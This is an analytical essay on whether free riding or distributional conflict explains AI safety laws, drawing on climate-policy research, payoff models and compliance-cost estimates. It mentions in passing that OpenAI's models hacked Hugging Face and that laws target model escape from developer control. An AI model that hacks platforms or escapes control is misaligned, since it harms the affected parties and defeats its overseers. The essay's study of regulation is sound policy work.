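# Whether collective action or distributional conflict better explains AI safety regulation

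## Two explanations of why AI safety rules pass or fail

AI safety regulation is law that requires the companies developing the most capable AI models to guard against severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. By the end of 2026, California had such a law in force, New York had one about to take effect, and the European Union had its AI Act, while the United States Congress had several bills but no statute. There are two competing explanations for this uneven record. One treats safety rules as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all contributed but each does better by not contributing. On this view, companies, states and countries would accept the rules if the others did, but hold back for fear of bearing the burden alone. The other explanation is distributional conflict, in which some people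 would lose from a rule, others would gain, and the outcome of their contest determines the rule.

Both explanations fit the recent behaviour of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a voluntary safety policy and promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do but will not promise to do alone. In an appendix, it says that if there is strong evidence that every competitor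 at the most advanced level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or beat their precautions, and will delay its own models until it can.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked Congress to legislate on risk assessment, auditing, outside evaluators and the speed of development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." They also quote David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, who replied that the plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that rules are shaped to serve the regulated industry or part of it. Sacks wrote that small makers of custom models cannot absorb the fixed costs as big laboratories can.

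A company that talks like this may fear bearing the cost alone, or it may simply not want the cost. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, accepted that the collective action problem is real. But they argued that a company that believes in the problem should lobby hard for regulation, and Anthropic's efforts seemed to them to fall short of that. They wrote within weeks of the February change. Anthropic has since circulated a draft federal bill, which answers part of their complaint but does not rule out less flattering readings of its motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and a slowdown that binds everyone may well leave the leader in front.

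OpenAI's record is harder to explain by a fear of acting alone. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its own models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to toughen the same law. SB 53 requires safety frameworks from large AI companies with $500 million or more in annual revenue, so OpenAI had opposed a law that would also have bound its main American rivals. A defender of that explanation could reply that California had little practical power over rivals abroad, or that OpenAI objected to state-by-state rules rather than to regulation itself. Even so, OpenAI's own situation changed far more between 2025 and 2026 than the list of companies the law covered.

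### What counts as AI safety regulation

A safety law can require developers to assess severe risks, disclose what they find, submit to audits, or obey limits on what they train and release. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify these companies by the amount of computation used in training, and often add a revenue test.

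Anthropic's draft bill has duties of all four kinds. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and undergo regular review by registered outside evaluators. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

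The state laws already adopted contain a different mix of requirements. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes requirements in California to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, an annual independent audit in Illinois from 2028, and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Federal policy has relied on voluntary measures, such as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes this commitment as a path towards self-regulation.

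Binding law is the core case because it can apply to companies that would rather not comply. Voluntary commitments are a useful comparison, since they show what a company will do when nobody can compel it or its rivals. Governments are in a similar position when they make treaties, as no higher authority can enforce the agreement.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, define it, is available to all, and one user leaves no less of it for the next. A stable climate qualifies. Ocean fish stocks do not, since a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest, and neither does a satellite network, whose owner can shut people out. A low risk of AI catastrophe resembles the climate, in that nobody can confine it to those who paid for it. Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit of this sort while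 leaving its cost to others. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies to supply too little safety for that reason: a company pays for its own precautions and captures only part of the benefit. (This does not hold for everything that goes by the name of AI safety. Customers will pay for a model that reliably does what they asked, so developers have a commercial reason to build one.)

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest version of the problem. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each adopt a safeguard that costs the adopter 3. Each safeguard is worth 2 to each developer, because a disaster at either company would bring public anger and lost business to both. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

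| | B adopts the safeguard | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the safeguard | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A does not | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a safeguard. If B adopts it, A gets 1 by adopting and 2 by not adopting. If B does not, A gets −1 by adopting and 0 by not adopting. A does better without the safeguard in both cases, and so does B, so neither adopts it and each gets 0, although each would have got 1 if both had adopted. If a law fines any developer without the safeguard more than 1, each company does better by adopting, whatever the other does. Both then get 1, so both should want the law. The collective action explanation depends on this last step, that the companies a rule would bind favour it despite their resistance.

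The table also shows why an unenforced promise to act if others act is weak, because A still gains by backing out once B has adopted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this inability to commit credibly among the obstacles that remain even when everyone agrees a measure would help. Reputation, repeated dealings or conviction can lead companies to keep such a promise. But a company that makes the promise sincerely has good reason to ask for enforcement too, as Amodei did.

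Only some safeguards create a prisoner's dilemma. If a safeguard costs each developer c, and one developer's adoption is worth b to every developer, including itself, then a developer that adopts alone nets b − c. If all n developers adopt, each nets nb − c. The safeguard therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma only if b < c < nb.

A company will adopt a safety measure alone when its own benefit (b) exceeds its cost (c). Some measures may cost little enough to meet this condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic unilaterally to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access, but left limits on the rate of progress to industry-wide coordination.

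When c is larger than nb, the companies are worse off when they all adopt than when none do. If the 2 in the example is changed to 1, each developer gets −1 when both adopt, so both would oppose the law even if it bound every rival. It might still be a good law, but the benefits that justified it would go to people whose payoffs are not in the table.

Much of the disagreement between the two explanations depends on which of these cases describes frontier AI, and nobody seems to have measured b. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the entire industry, so a mandate might even raise profits if it prevented an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident. Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, is less optimistic, and counts developers' economic interest in deploying quickly among the forces that defeated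 most early safety proposals. Developers can at least observe the cost, c. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that can see c in its accounts but has to guess at b will probably lean towards resisting regulation.

The small model also leaves out the customers a developer may lose if it slows down alone. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) extends the concern to countries, which may slow or forgo regulation to stay competitive. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* similarly describes most states as wary that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere.

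### Winners and losers

Distributional conflict can explain why a rule passes or fails even without a collective action problem. A rule can fail because the people it would hurt have more power than the people it would help, and it can pass because a powerful group benefits from it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often reflects the interests of the regulated rather than those of the public.

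In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a more flexible scheme that sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits are each concentrated on a few people or diffuse across many.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name for it | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | A handful of frontier developers must publish safety frameworks; the public gets a slightly lower risk of catastrophe |
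| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | A licensed professional must review AI work in that profession; the profession keeps its income and every customer pays a little more |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | The law restricts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run; sellers of closed models gain and makers of open ones lose |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Taxpayers fund a government institute that tests models on everyone's behalf |

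Client politics tends to be quiet, since the beneficiaries are keen and hardly anyone else notices. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the source of the licensed reviewer example, warns that a central AI regulator would give organised groups a single place to lobby for such rules. Interest-group politics is a fight between organised camps. Majoritarian politics depends on whether the broad public thinks a rule is worth having. Laws are difficult to pass in entrepreneurial politics, because the opponents are few, well informed and motivated, while most beneficiaries do not know they benefit. Wilson thought such laws pass when a skilled advocate, the "entrepreneur", uses a scandal or disaster to create public demand for them.

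Frontier safety law looks entrepreneurial at first, but Sacks in effect disputes that classification. If the large laboratories can bear the cost of a rule and their challengers cannot, the rule has concentrated winners as well. How far he is right depends on whom a given law covers. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover only developers with very large models and either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Few start-ups would come near those thresholds. Sacks's argument is stronger when the challengers are well funded, or when rules cover cheap open-weight models. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute calls many of the safety views "very genuinely held" but still sees companies with little protection against cheaper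 rivals. Companies can sincerely support rules that also serve their interests, so their motives are a poor guide to which explanation is correct.

### Two meanings of "collective action"

The phrase "collective action" is ambiguous here, because writers also use it for an argument that belongs to the distributional side. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue interests all their members share because campaigning is itself a public good. Each member of a large group gains little from success, can hardly affect the result, and benefits whether or not they helped. Small groups with large stakes organise more easily.

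Suppose a safety rule is worth $10 to each of 100 million people and costs five developers $50 million each. Its benefits total $1 billion and its costs total $250 million. Yet the rule may well fail, because no citizen has reason to spend more than $10 to get it passed, and most will spend nothing, while each developer could sensibly spend millions to stop it. Leicht describes AI policy similarly, as an "asymmetric mobilisation" in which most people care little and marginal interest groups do the negotiating.

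In Olson's problem, citizens are the free riders. Developers oppose the rule, and they win because the citizens who would benefit from it do not campaign for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developers free ride on each other. They would all gain from being bound, but mistrust stops them from acting on this shared interest. That mistrust calls for monitoring and penalties that cover every developer. Olson's problem calls for organisation, which could come from a union or campaign group that already has members, a politician who sees votes in the issue, or a donor with enough at stake to pay for the campaign alone. Olson called a group "privileged" when some member has reason to provide the good without help, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might sometimes play this role in AI safety.

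Disputes over AI safety rules involve a fairly stable set of groups. Frontier developers bear the legal duties, and their investors bear much of the cost of delay. Smaller firms may fall below a law's threshold or may fear that it will cover them later; *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) notes that some competitors have pushed back against the large developers' calls for regulation. Deployers, the businesses that build on other companies' models, are affected mainly through their contracts. Safety groups try to represent the diffuse public, and unions try to represent workers, whose worries about jobs overlap only partly with worries about catastrophic risk. American states and national governments write the rules while competing to attract the industry. Voters each have a small stake and usually other priorities, but The Business Times reported that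 Democratic victories in the 2026 midterm elections, together with growing public concern, had made federal safety legislation more likely.

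## What each explanation predicts and how to test it

Political scientists have already debated these two explanations of climate policy. For about thirty years, most international relations scholars treated climate change as a collective action problem among countries. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) examined statistics, archives and interviews with political elites, and found the evidence for free riding weak given the theory's influence. They thought distributional conflict within countries could explain the record without free riding.

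Their test design also applies to AI. They asked what an observer should see if each theory were true, and distinguished a strong version of the collective action theory from a weak one.

In the strong version of the collective action theory, fear of free riding decides what governments do. They hold back until a treaty binds the others, and they cut their own efforts when others defect. In the weak version, that fear is one of several influences, including domestic politics. A government may act alone, but it will do less than if it could count on others. If distributive conflict is the better theory, governments should adopt climate policies when domestic supporters beat domestic opponents, and foreign defections should matter little.

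Aklin and Mildenberger argued that the strong version fails in many important cases. In 2001, President George W. Bush took the United States, then the world's largest emitter, out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which rich countries promised to limit their emissions. If the strong version were right, other governments would then have dropped their plans, but the European Union and Japan ratified the protocol the following year, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005.

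The Byrd–Hagel resolution looks like better evidence for free riding. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. This position fits conditional cooperation, in which an actor accepts limits if, and only if, others accept them too. Aklin and Mildenberger instead attributed the resolution to domestic conflict. It also ruled out any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, a condition unrelated to free riding, and Robert Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state. Still, most of the 95 senators did not come from coal states, so coal alone is a weak explanation for the unanimous vote.

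They also pointed to polls in which more than 60% of Americans were unconditional supporters, people who want their country to cut emissions whatever other countries do. A politician with voters like these has little reason to wait for China. (A poll answer costs nothing, of course, and some of that support might disappear once fuel prices rose.)

*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger 2023) reports three experiments in ten countries with large carbon emissions, which tested whether one government's pledge would raise public support for climate action in other countries. Only unconditional pledges did. This counts against using offers to act if others act as a way to build support abroad. But it also means that people respond to what foreign governments promise, which fits poorly with the idea that climate politics is purely domestic.

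### Why acting alone does not refute free riding

In their 2020 article, Aklin and Mildenberger assumed that governments facing a collective action problem would reciprocate each other's policies and do nothing without a formal agreement. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) argued in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that the standard models imply neither, so Aklin and Mildenberger's failure to find these patterns is not evidence against the models.

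A small example bears them out. Two parties, i and j, could be countries or companies. Each chooses an amount of effort, a, to put into preventing a shared harm, and party i's payoff is

U_i = b(a_i + a_j) − (c/2)a_i²

Here b is the value to i of a unit of effort, no matter who makes it, and c determines how fast i's own costs rise. Because the cost term squares effort, the first precautions cost little and later ones cost steadily more. This is the main difference from the prisoner's dilemma in the previous section, where a developer either adopted a safeguard or did not.

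If i increases its effort slightly, it gains b and loses c × a_i per unit of added effort. It stops at a_i = b/c, where the two are equal. With b = 10 and c = 5, each party acting alone chooses an effort of 2. But each unit of effort also gives the other party 10, so their combined payoff is highest where 2b = c × a, at an effort of 4 each. The table gives i's payoff for each combination.

| | j chooses 4 | j chooses 2 | j chooses 0 |
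|---|---|---|---|
| i chooses 4 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| i chooses 2 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| i chooses 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Whatever j does, i does best by choosing 2. So both choose 2 and get 30 each, when they could have had 40 each. This is free riding, even though both parties contribute something. There is no reciprocity, since j's effort does not appear in the formula b/c. A free-riding model therefore predicts that i will keep its policy even if j stops contributing.

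With a small change, the model predicts the opposite of reciprocity. Suppose the value of another unit starts at 14 and falls by 1 with each unit the two parties supply between them, because the first units remove the worst of the danger. Both parties still settle on 2. If j then quits, i raises its effort to about 2.3, and if j goes up to 4, i drops to about 1.7. On this version, we would expect Europe to persist after 2001 as a free rider whose partner had quit.

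Reciprocity requires a further condition, such as repeated dealings. Suppose the parties meet every year, and each promises to choose 4 for as long as the other does. A party that breaks the promise gets 50 instead of 40 that year, then 30 instead of 40 in every later year. It will keep the promise if it values each year's payoff at least half as much as the previous year's. Defection has consequences in this arrangement, but the other party falls back from 4 to 2, not to 0. Reciprocity can also come from a sense of fairness, or from a commercial race in which a party loses less by holding back when its rival does too.

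Anthropic's 2026 safety policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends only for the whole industry. A company facing a collective action problem may still take some safety measures alone, so Anthropic's unilateral measures are not evidence for or against such a problem. To test the collective action explanation, one would have to see whether Anthropic moves towards its industry-wide recommendations when its competitors do.

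Aklin and Mildenberger replied to the objection in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), arguing that the other side still had to provide evidence. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, but the demand for evidence is also reasonable, because if a model is compatible with both action and inaction, neither outcome gives it much support. Aklin and Mildenberger had already conceded in 2020 that the subtler collective action theories predict the same facts as theories of domestic conflict, so the remaining disagreement is largely over which explanation to believe by default.

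### Sharper tests on climate data

One way out is to find a prediction that free riding makes and other explanations do not. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, found one in the size of countries. When the United States cuts its emissions, a fair share of the people who benefit are Americans. When Sweden does the same, almost all of them live somewhere else. If each government counts only its own residents, a country's carbon price should therefore be

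τ_i = P_i × b′(A)

where P_i is the country's population and b′(A) is the value to one person of a little more emissions reduction, given the world's total reduction A. A country with thirty times Sweden's population should have thirty times its carbon price, if they are otherwise alike.

Schmidt and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2020 carbon prices, allowing for income per person, projected climate damage and other differences, and did not find it. They also cite a survey by Kornek and colleagues of experts from the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which opposition from special interests ranked as the most important obstacle to climate policy and free riding ranked below most other options.

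The missing size effect is evidence against free riding, but it does not establish that distributional conflict is the explanation, because governments that cared equally about everyone in the world would not show a size effect either. In the two-party example, a party that counts j's benefits along with its own chooses 4 even if j does nothing.

Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. Houskeeper found in *Explaining National Variation in Climate Change Mitigation* that national costs and benefits, combined with a country's size, strongly predict differences in yearly emissions. Houskeeper measured effort by comparing actual changes in emissions with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, whereas Schmidt and colleagues used prices. It is not obvious which measure is better. Banihashemi and Barfuss (2026) fitted ten versions of simple games to the history of carbon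 dioxide emissions and found free riding more likely than a coordination problem, in which each party would willingly do its part if it were sure the others would do theirs. They compared types of game with each other, so their study is less useful for judging whether domestic conflict would have explained emissions better than any of the games.

Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested whether countries do less when others do more, as most formal models of free riding assume. He used climate laws from 199 countries and the European Union between 1990 and 2024. Countries tended to pass more laws in the year after the rest of the world passed more, even after he allowed for each country's own trend. He found the same pattern using two indices of how strict environmental policies are. Melnick describes these results as correlations, not causal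 effects.

His explanation is that governments learn from each other. When a country sees others invest in green policy, it takes this as a sign that the policy is worthwhile, which can outweigh the temptation to free ride. *Catalytic cooperation* (Hale 2018) had already challenged the usual diagnosis of climate mitigation as a tragedy of the commons, partly because early movers can make action cheaper for everyone who follows. In the two-party example, if i's effort lowers c from 5 to 4 for j, j's best choice rises from 2 to 2.5. j does more because the measure has become cheaper, though an observer who saw j follow i might call it reciprocity.

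This matters for AI because frontier laws resemble each other. Once California has drafted definitions and companies have written their safety frameworks to comply with them, a similar law in New York is easier for both legislators and companies. So New York's adoption of a law after California is weak evidence that New York had been waiting for another state to share the burden.

The size test does not work well on a few American states. California has about three times as many people as Illinois, so on the free-riding account it should have the stricter law, but only the Illinois law includes an annual independent audit. The simple version of the test also leaves out the fact that California has most of the companies, and so more to lose. Researchers can try to adjust for such differences when they have thousands of observations, but with only a handful of AI laws, they can learn more from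 the order of events, who supported and opposed each law, and the details of its text.

### When both explanations fit

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same facts, so we cannot use those facts to choose between them. Suppose a senator votes against an AI safety bill and says that China will not follow. The senator may really want the rule but fear that America would bear the burden alone. Or the senator may have a data centre company in the state and would vote against the bill even if China had already passed the same rule. The vote and the speech are the same in both cases.

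People who would oppose a rule anyway have good reason to use this argument. It lets them agree that the danger is real and sound public-spirited, and it sets a condition that the bill's sponsors cannot meet. When Canada's government announced in 2011 that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol, it complained that the treaty did not cover the United States or China. Canada also had a large and growing oil industry, and either the treaty's limited coverage or the interests of that industry would have been reason enough to leave.

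Aldal, in *Exploring the problem structure of policy making*, found that governments also change their argument to suit the audience. She classified statements from five countries that submitted stronger climate pledges in 2022 (Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates), using Aklin and Mildenberger's predictions. The governments used the language of collective action more often in speeches at international climate conferences than in press releases at home. Australia and Norway, the two democracies, spoke more of distributive conflict than the others did. The sample includes no country that refused to strengthen its pledge, but it is enough to show that officials talk about free riding differently to different audiences.

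A more informative test is how opponents of a rule respond when rivals adopt it. A conditional cooperator should then support the rule, while someone who simply dislikes the cost will find another objection. Such cases are rare, and the condition for support is often so vague that an opponent can always reply that the foreign rule is weaker or that nobody enforces it.

Sometimes an actor's behaviour towards others gives it away. Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, discuss Saudi Arabia's efforts to undermine a UN scientific report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. On the usual account this would be free riding, but a free rider wants everyone else to cut emissions. In the payoff table, i gains 20 whenever j goes from 2 to 4. Saudi Arabia was trying to stop anyone from acting, since any cut in emissions anywhere lowers the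 value of its oil. Colgan, Green and Hale call this obstruction. By the same reasoning, a developer that merely wanted to free ride would be pleased to see rules that bound only its rivals, and would have no reason to pay for a campaign against them. (It might still do so if it expected the rules to spread.)

Some actors do not believe in the risk at all. A legislator who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction sees b as zero and chooses zero effort whatever anyone else does. To that legislator, an agreement in which both sides choose 4 brings no benefit and a cost of 40. The legislator is not free riding, because he or she sees no benefit to enjoy at others' expense. Evidence about the risk might change the legislator's mind, but promises from China will not.

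| Actor | If others adopt the rule first | If a law would bind everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Free rider | Enjoys the benefit and does no more than before | Supports it |
| Conditional cooperator | Follows | Supports it |
| Someone who would lose even if all complied | Still objects, and may try to stop the others too | Opposes it |
| Someone who doubts the risk | Is unmoved, and may think the others foolish | Opposes it if it costs anything |

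Before a law exists, all four types of company may say no. Their responses differ only when others act or when a binding law is on offer, so a case in which neither happened will probably not distinguish them. A real company can also combine types. A developer might believe in the risk, want its rivals bound, and still fight over an audit requirement that would cost it more than it would cost them.

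### How a rule changes its own politics

The example with i and j has no history, except in the version with repeated dealings, but distributional conflict usually leaves one side richer or stronger for the next round. Once a rule is in force, it affects who supports it, who opposes it and what they can do, which political scientists call policy feedback. Policy feedback is the main reason the two explanations predict different things about whether a rule will last.

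Colgan, Green and Hale built a theory of climate politics on this idea. They divide people by the assets they hold, including workers' skills. Some people hold assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields and cattle farms, while others hold assets that it threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. Each group wants policies that protect the value of its own assets at the expense of the other's.

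They also assume that valuable assets bring political power, partly because the owners can pay for lobbying and partly because politicians hesitate to harm an important industry even if it never lobbies. A policy that lowers the value of oil fields therefore leaves oil companies with less power to fight the next policy. If that continues long enough, climate policy sustains itself. If the oil companies defeat the early policies, the process can run the other way. The conflict is fiercest where owners could lose all of something central to them and cannot easily sell up or retrain, which Colgan, Green and Hale call existential politics.

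The theory needs some adjustment for AI. A hurricane does little harm to the value of most oil fields, so oil field owners and beach house owners are largely on opposite sides. But a disaster caused by one company's model could lower the value of every company's models. Because frontier developers hold assets that are both dangerous and vulnerable, some of them might support a kind of rule that oil companies would not. Their support depends on how much the rule would hurt their business. A duty to publish a safety framework leaves the business intact, but a long halt to training could destroy a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres, so one would expect that company to fight it hard.

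Delay also affects climate and AI politics differently. Each year of climate damage should, in principle, give more people something to lose from inaction. In AI, the industry's wealth has grown faster than any visible damage from its models, so delay has probably favoured the developers. A law that might have passed over their objections in one year could be impossible to pass two years later.

A safety law could gain defenders once it is in force. A company that has already hired a compliance team and written its framework saves less from repeal than it would have saved from defeating the bill, and it may want competitors to face the same duties. If the law requires outside audits, the auditors' income depends on it. The law can also gain opponents, for instance when a start-up grows past the threshold and has to pay for lawyers it didn't need before.

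President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, did not last long enough to gain such defenders. When President Trump revoked it in January 2025, it was about fifteen months old, few people's income depended on it, and he needed only a signature to cancel it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the revocation to political transition and adds that new leaders often put competitiveness ahead of cooperation. Either explanation could fit that account. The new administration may have thought that safety rules would make America lose its lead over China, or it may have answered to a coalition that disliked the rules anyway.

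With policy feedback included, the two explanations make the following predictions.

| | Collective action problem | Distributional conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | A rule passes when those it would bind expect it to bind their rivals too | A rule passes when its supporters gain strength, its opponents lose strength, or a concession buys some of them off |
| Endurance | The rule lasts while others keep to theirs and someone can check; after a defection, effort falls to what each would do alone | The rule lasts if those who gain from it can defend it; an election or a richer opposition can end it, whatever others do |
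| Coalitions | Companies that the rule would bind support it as a group, provided that it covers all of them | Companies divide according to what the rule costs them and their rivals, and find allies among unions, safety groups or other industries |

The row on coalitions probably separates the explanations best. If fear of acting alone were all that held developers back, they should support a national law that covers every one of them and disagree only about enforcement. If they still divide over the content of the law, with each side preferring terms that suit its own business, distributional conflict is at least part of the explanation. The test for endurance is whether the rule weakened after a rival abandoned its own rule or after the rule's supporters lost an election. When both happen in the same year, the dates will not help much.

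### Rival explanations and five questions

Neither explanation may be right for a particular law. The most obvious alternative is that an incident prompted it. OpenAI asked California for tougher rules a month after its own models hacked Hugging Face, and the hack alone could explain the timing, without free riding or a change in who pays. An incident can also lead to regulation in ways that fit either explanation. It can persuade developers that they share a danger, as the collective action explanation would suggest, or give the public a reason to organise, as the distributional one would.

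Partisanship is another possible explanation. Legislators may vote with their party on a bill whose costs and benefits they have barely considered, and a new president may cancel a rule mainly because the previous one signed it. One sign of partisanship is politicians changing sides when their party gains or loses power, even though nothing has changed for the companies or foreign rivals.

Beliefs about risk can also matter on their own. Schmidt and colleagues cite work by Levi and colleagues on carbon prices in more than 200 countries and regions. Good governance and public belief in climate change were the best predictors of a carbon price, while fossil fuel consumption was a major barrier. Melnick likewise found stricter policies where the public gave climate change a higher priority. Beliefs and economic interests can therefore both help explain the same policies, and the same is probably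 true for AI.

These are the questions to ask of each AI case:

1. Did positions change when others acted? A company or government that drops its opposition after its rivals accept similar rules is behaving like a conditional cooperator. But it may also have learned that the rules were cheaper than it feared, so its stated reasons and the timing both matter. If it had named its condition in advance, the evidence is much better.

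2. Do the sides match who pays and who gains? Distributional conflict predicts that they will. A company that supports a rule that costs it a lot and its competitors little is awkward for this explanation, as is a group that campaigns hard with nothing material to gain. It is best to estimate the costs before looking at who took which side, since it is easy to invent an interest afterwards for anyone.

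3. What changed just before passage? If the text and the coalition stayed the same but a neighbouring state passed its own law, that favours collective action. If the sponsors removed a liability clause and the opposition melted away, that favours distributional conflict. An incident or an election in the same weeks points to one of the rivals.

4. Did the rule survive others' defection? If a state keeps its law after another state repeals a similar one, this rules out the strong version of collective action, in which everyone waits for everyone else. It does not rule out the weak version, because i still chooses 2 when j chooses 0. What would count for the weak version is a partial retreat, in which the state drops the expensive duties and keeps the cheap ones.

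5. Does the text provide for monitoring and reciprocity, or for exemptions and compensation? People who fear free riding should want inspections, penalties for defectors, or a clause that delays a duty until others adopt it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses a stronger device, which is to make the whole industry liable for the losses from a catastrophe that one member causes, so that each company has a reason to watch the others. People who are settling a distributional conflict should trade in exemptions, delays and payments to the losers. Colgan, Green and Hale give a grim historical example, in which the British Parliament paid compensation to slave owners when it abolished slavery. Most AI laws will contain some of both, and a threshold that spares small companies may be there only because a regulator with a small staff cannot inspect hundreds of them.

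## Who pays for frontier AI rules and who gains

To judge whether the sides in a dispute over an AI rule match who pays and who gains, one needs at least a rough idea of the amounts. A rule's compliance cost is the spending, delay, legal exposure and lost business it causes for the companies it binds. Staff time, paperwork, testing and audits are fairly easy to estimate. Delay, lawsuits, lost trade secrets and cancelled releases are much harder to estimate and probably account for most of the cost.

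### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a think tank that favoured strict rules, costed the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which was harder on general-purpose models than the other versions under negotiation. It drew on public data, expert interviews and compliance costs in industries such as medical devices. The estimate includes five extra staff working three months or more on each model at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation that the developer fails once and has to repeat, and a documentation and quality-control system.

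Most American estimates measure compliance in hours. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department estimated that its proposed quarterly reports on large models and computing clusters would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided that total by 15, the largest number of companies the department expected the rule to cover. He then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and make their own estimates. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he applied a similar method to the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill.

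| Source | Rule | Method | Cost to one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Parliament's 2023 draft of the EU AI Act | Salaries, interviews and comparison with other industries | About €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model |
| Federal Register | Proposed federal reporting rule, 2024 | The department's own total, shared among 15 companies | 333 hours a year |
| Rinehart | The same federal rule | Three chatbots | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year |
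| Rinehart | New York's RAISE bill, June 2025 | Several chatbots | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |

None of these estimates is very reliable. Rinehart admits that the chatbot figures are "heroic", and several trade associations told the Commerce Department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

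Still, the errors would have to be very large for paperwork to be a serious burden on these companies. The highest estimate, 2,810 hours, would cost a developer about $1.1 million at $395 an hour, the highest contractor rate in Rinehart's article. The large developers that California regulates each have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so this is at most 0.22% of revenue, and far less for a company like Google.

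The Future Society estimated compliance costs at 1.34% of investment for a model trained with 10^24 operations and 0.07% for one trained with 10^26. These percentages somewhat understate the burden because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can use to train more than one model. If ten models shared the hardware, the cost at 10^26 would rise to about 0.6% of the investment in each, which is still small.

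All four estimates leave out the costs that executives are likely to worry about most. One is delay, which can cost far more than the paperwork that causes it. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) mentions the environmental impact statements that American law requires for major federal projects. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office put their cost at between $250,000 and $2 million each, but the average one took 1,675 days. No frontier law works like this, but even a much shorter wait could be expensive. If a new model would earn $5 million in weekly profit, a six-week delay would cost up to $30 million, or about 27 times the paperwork bill above.

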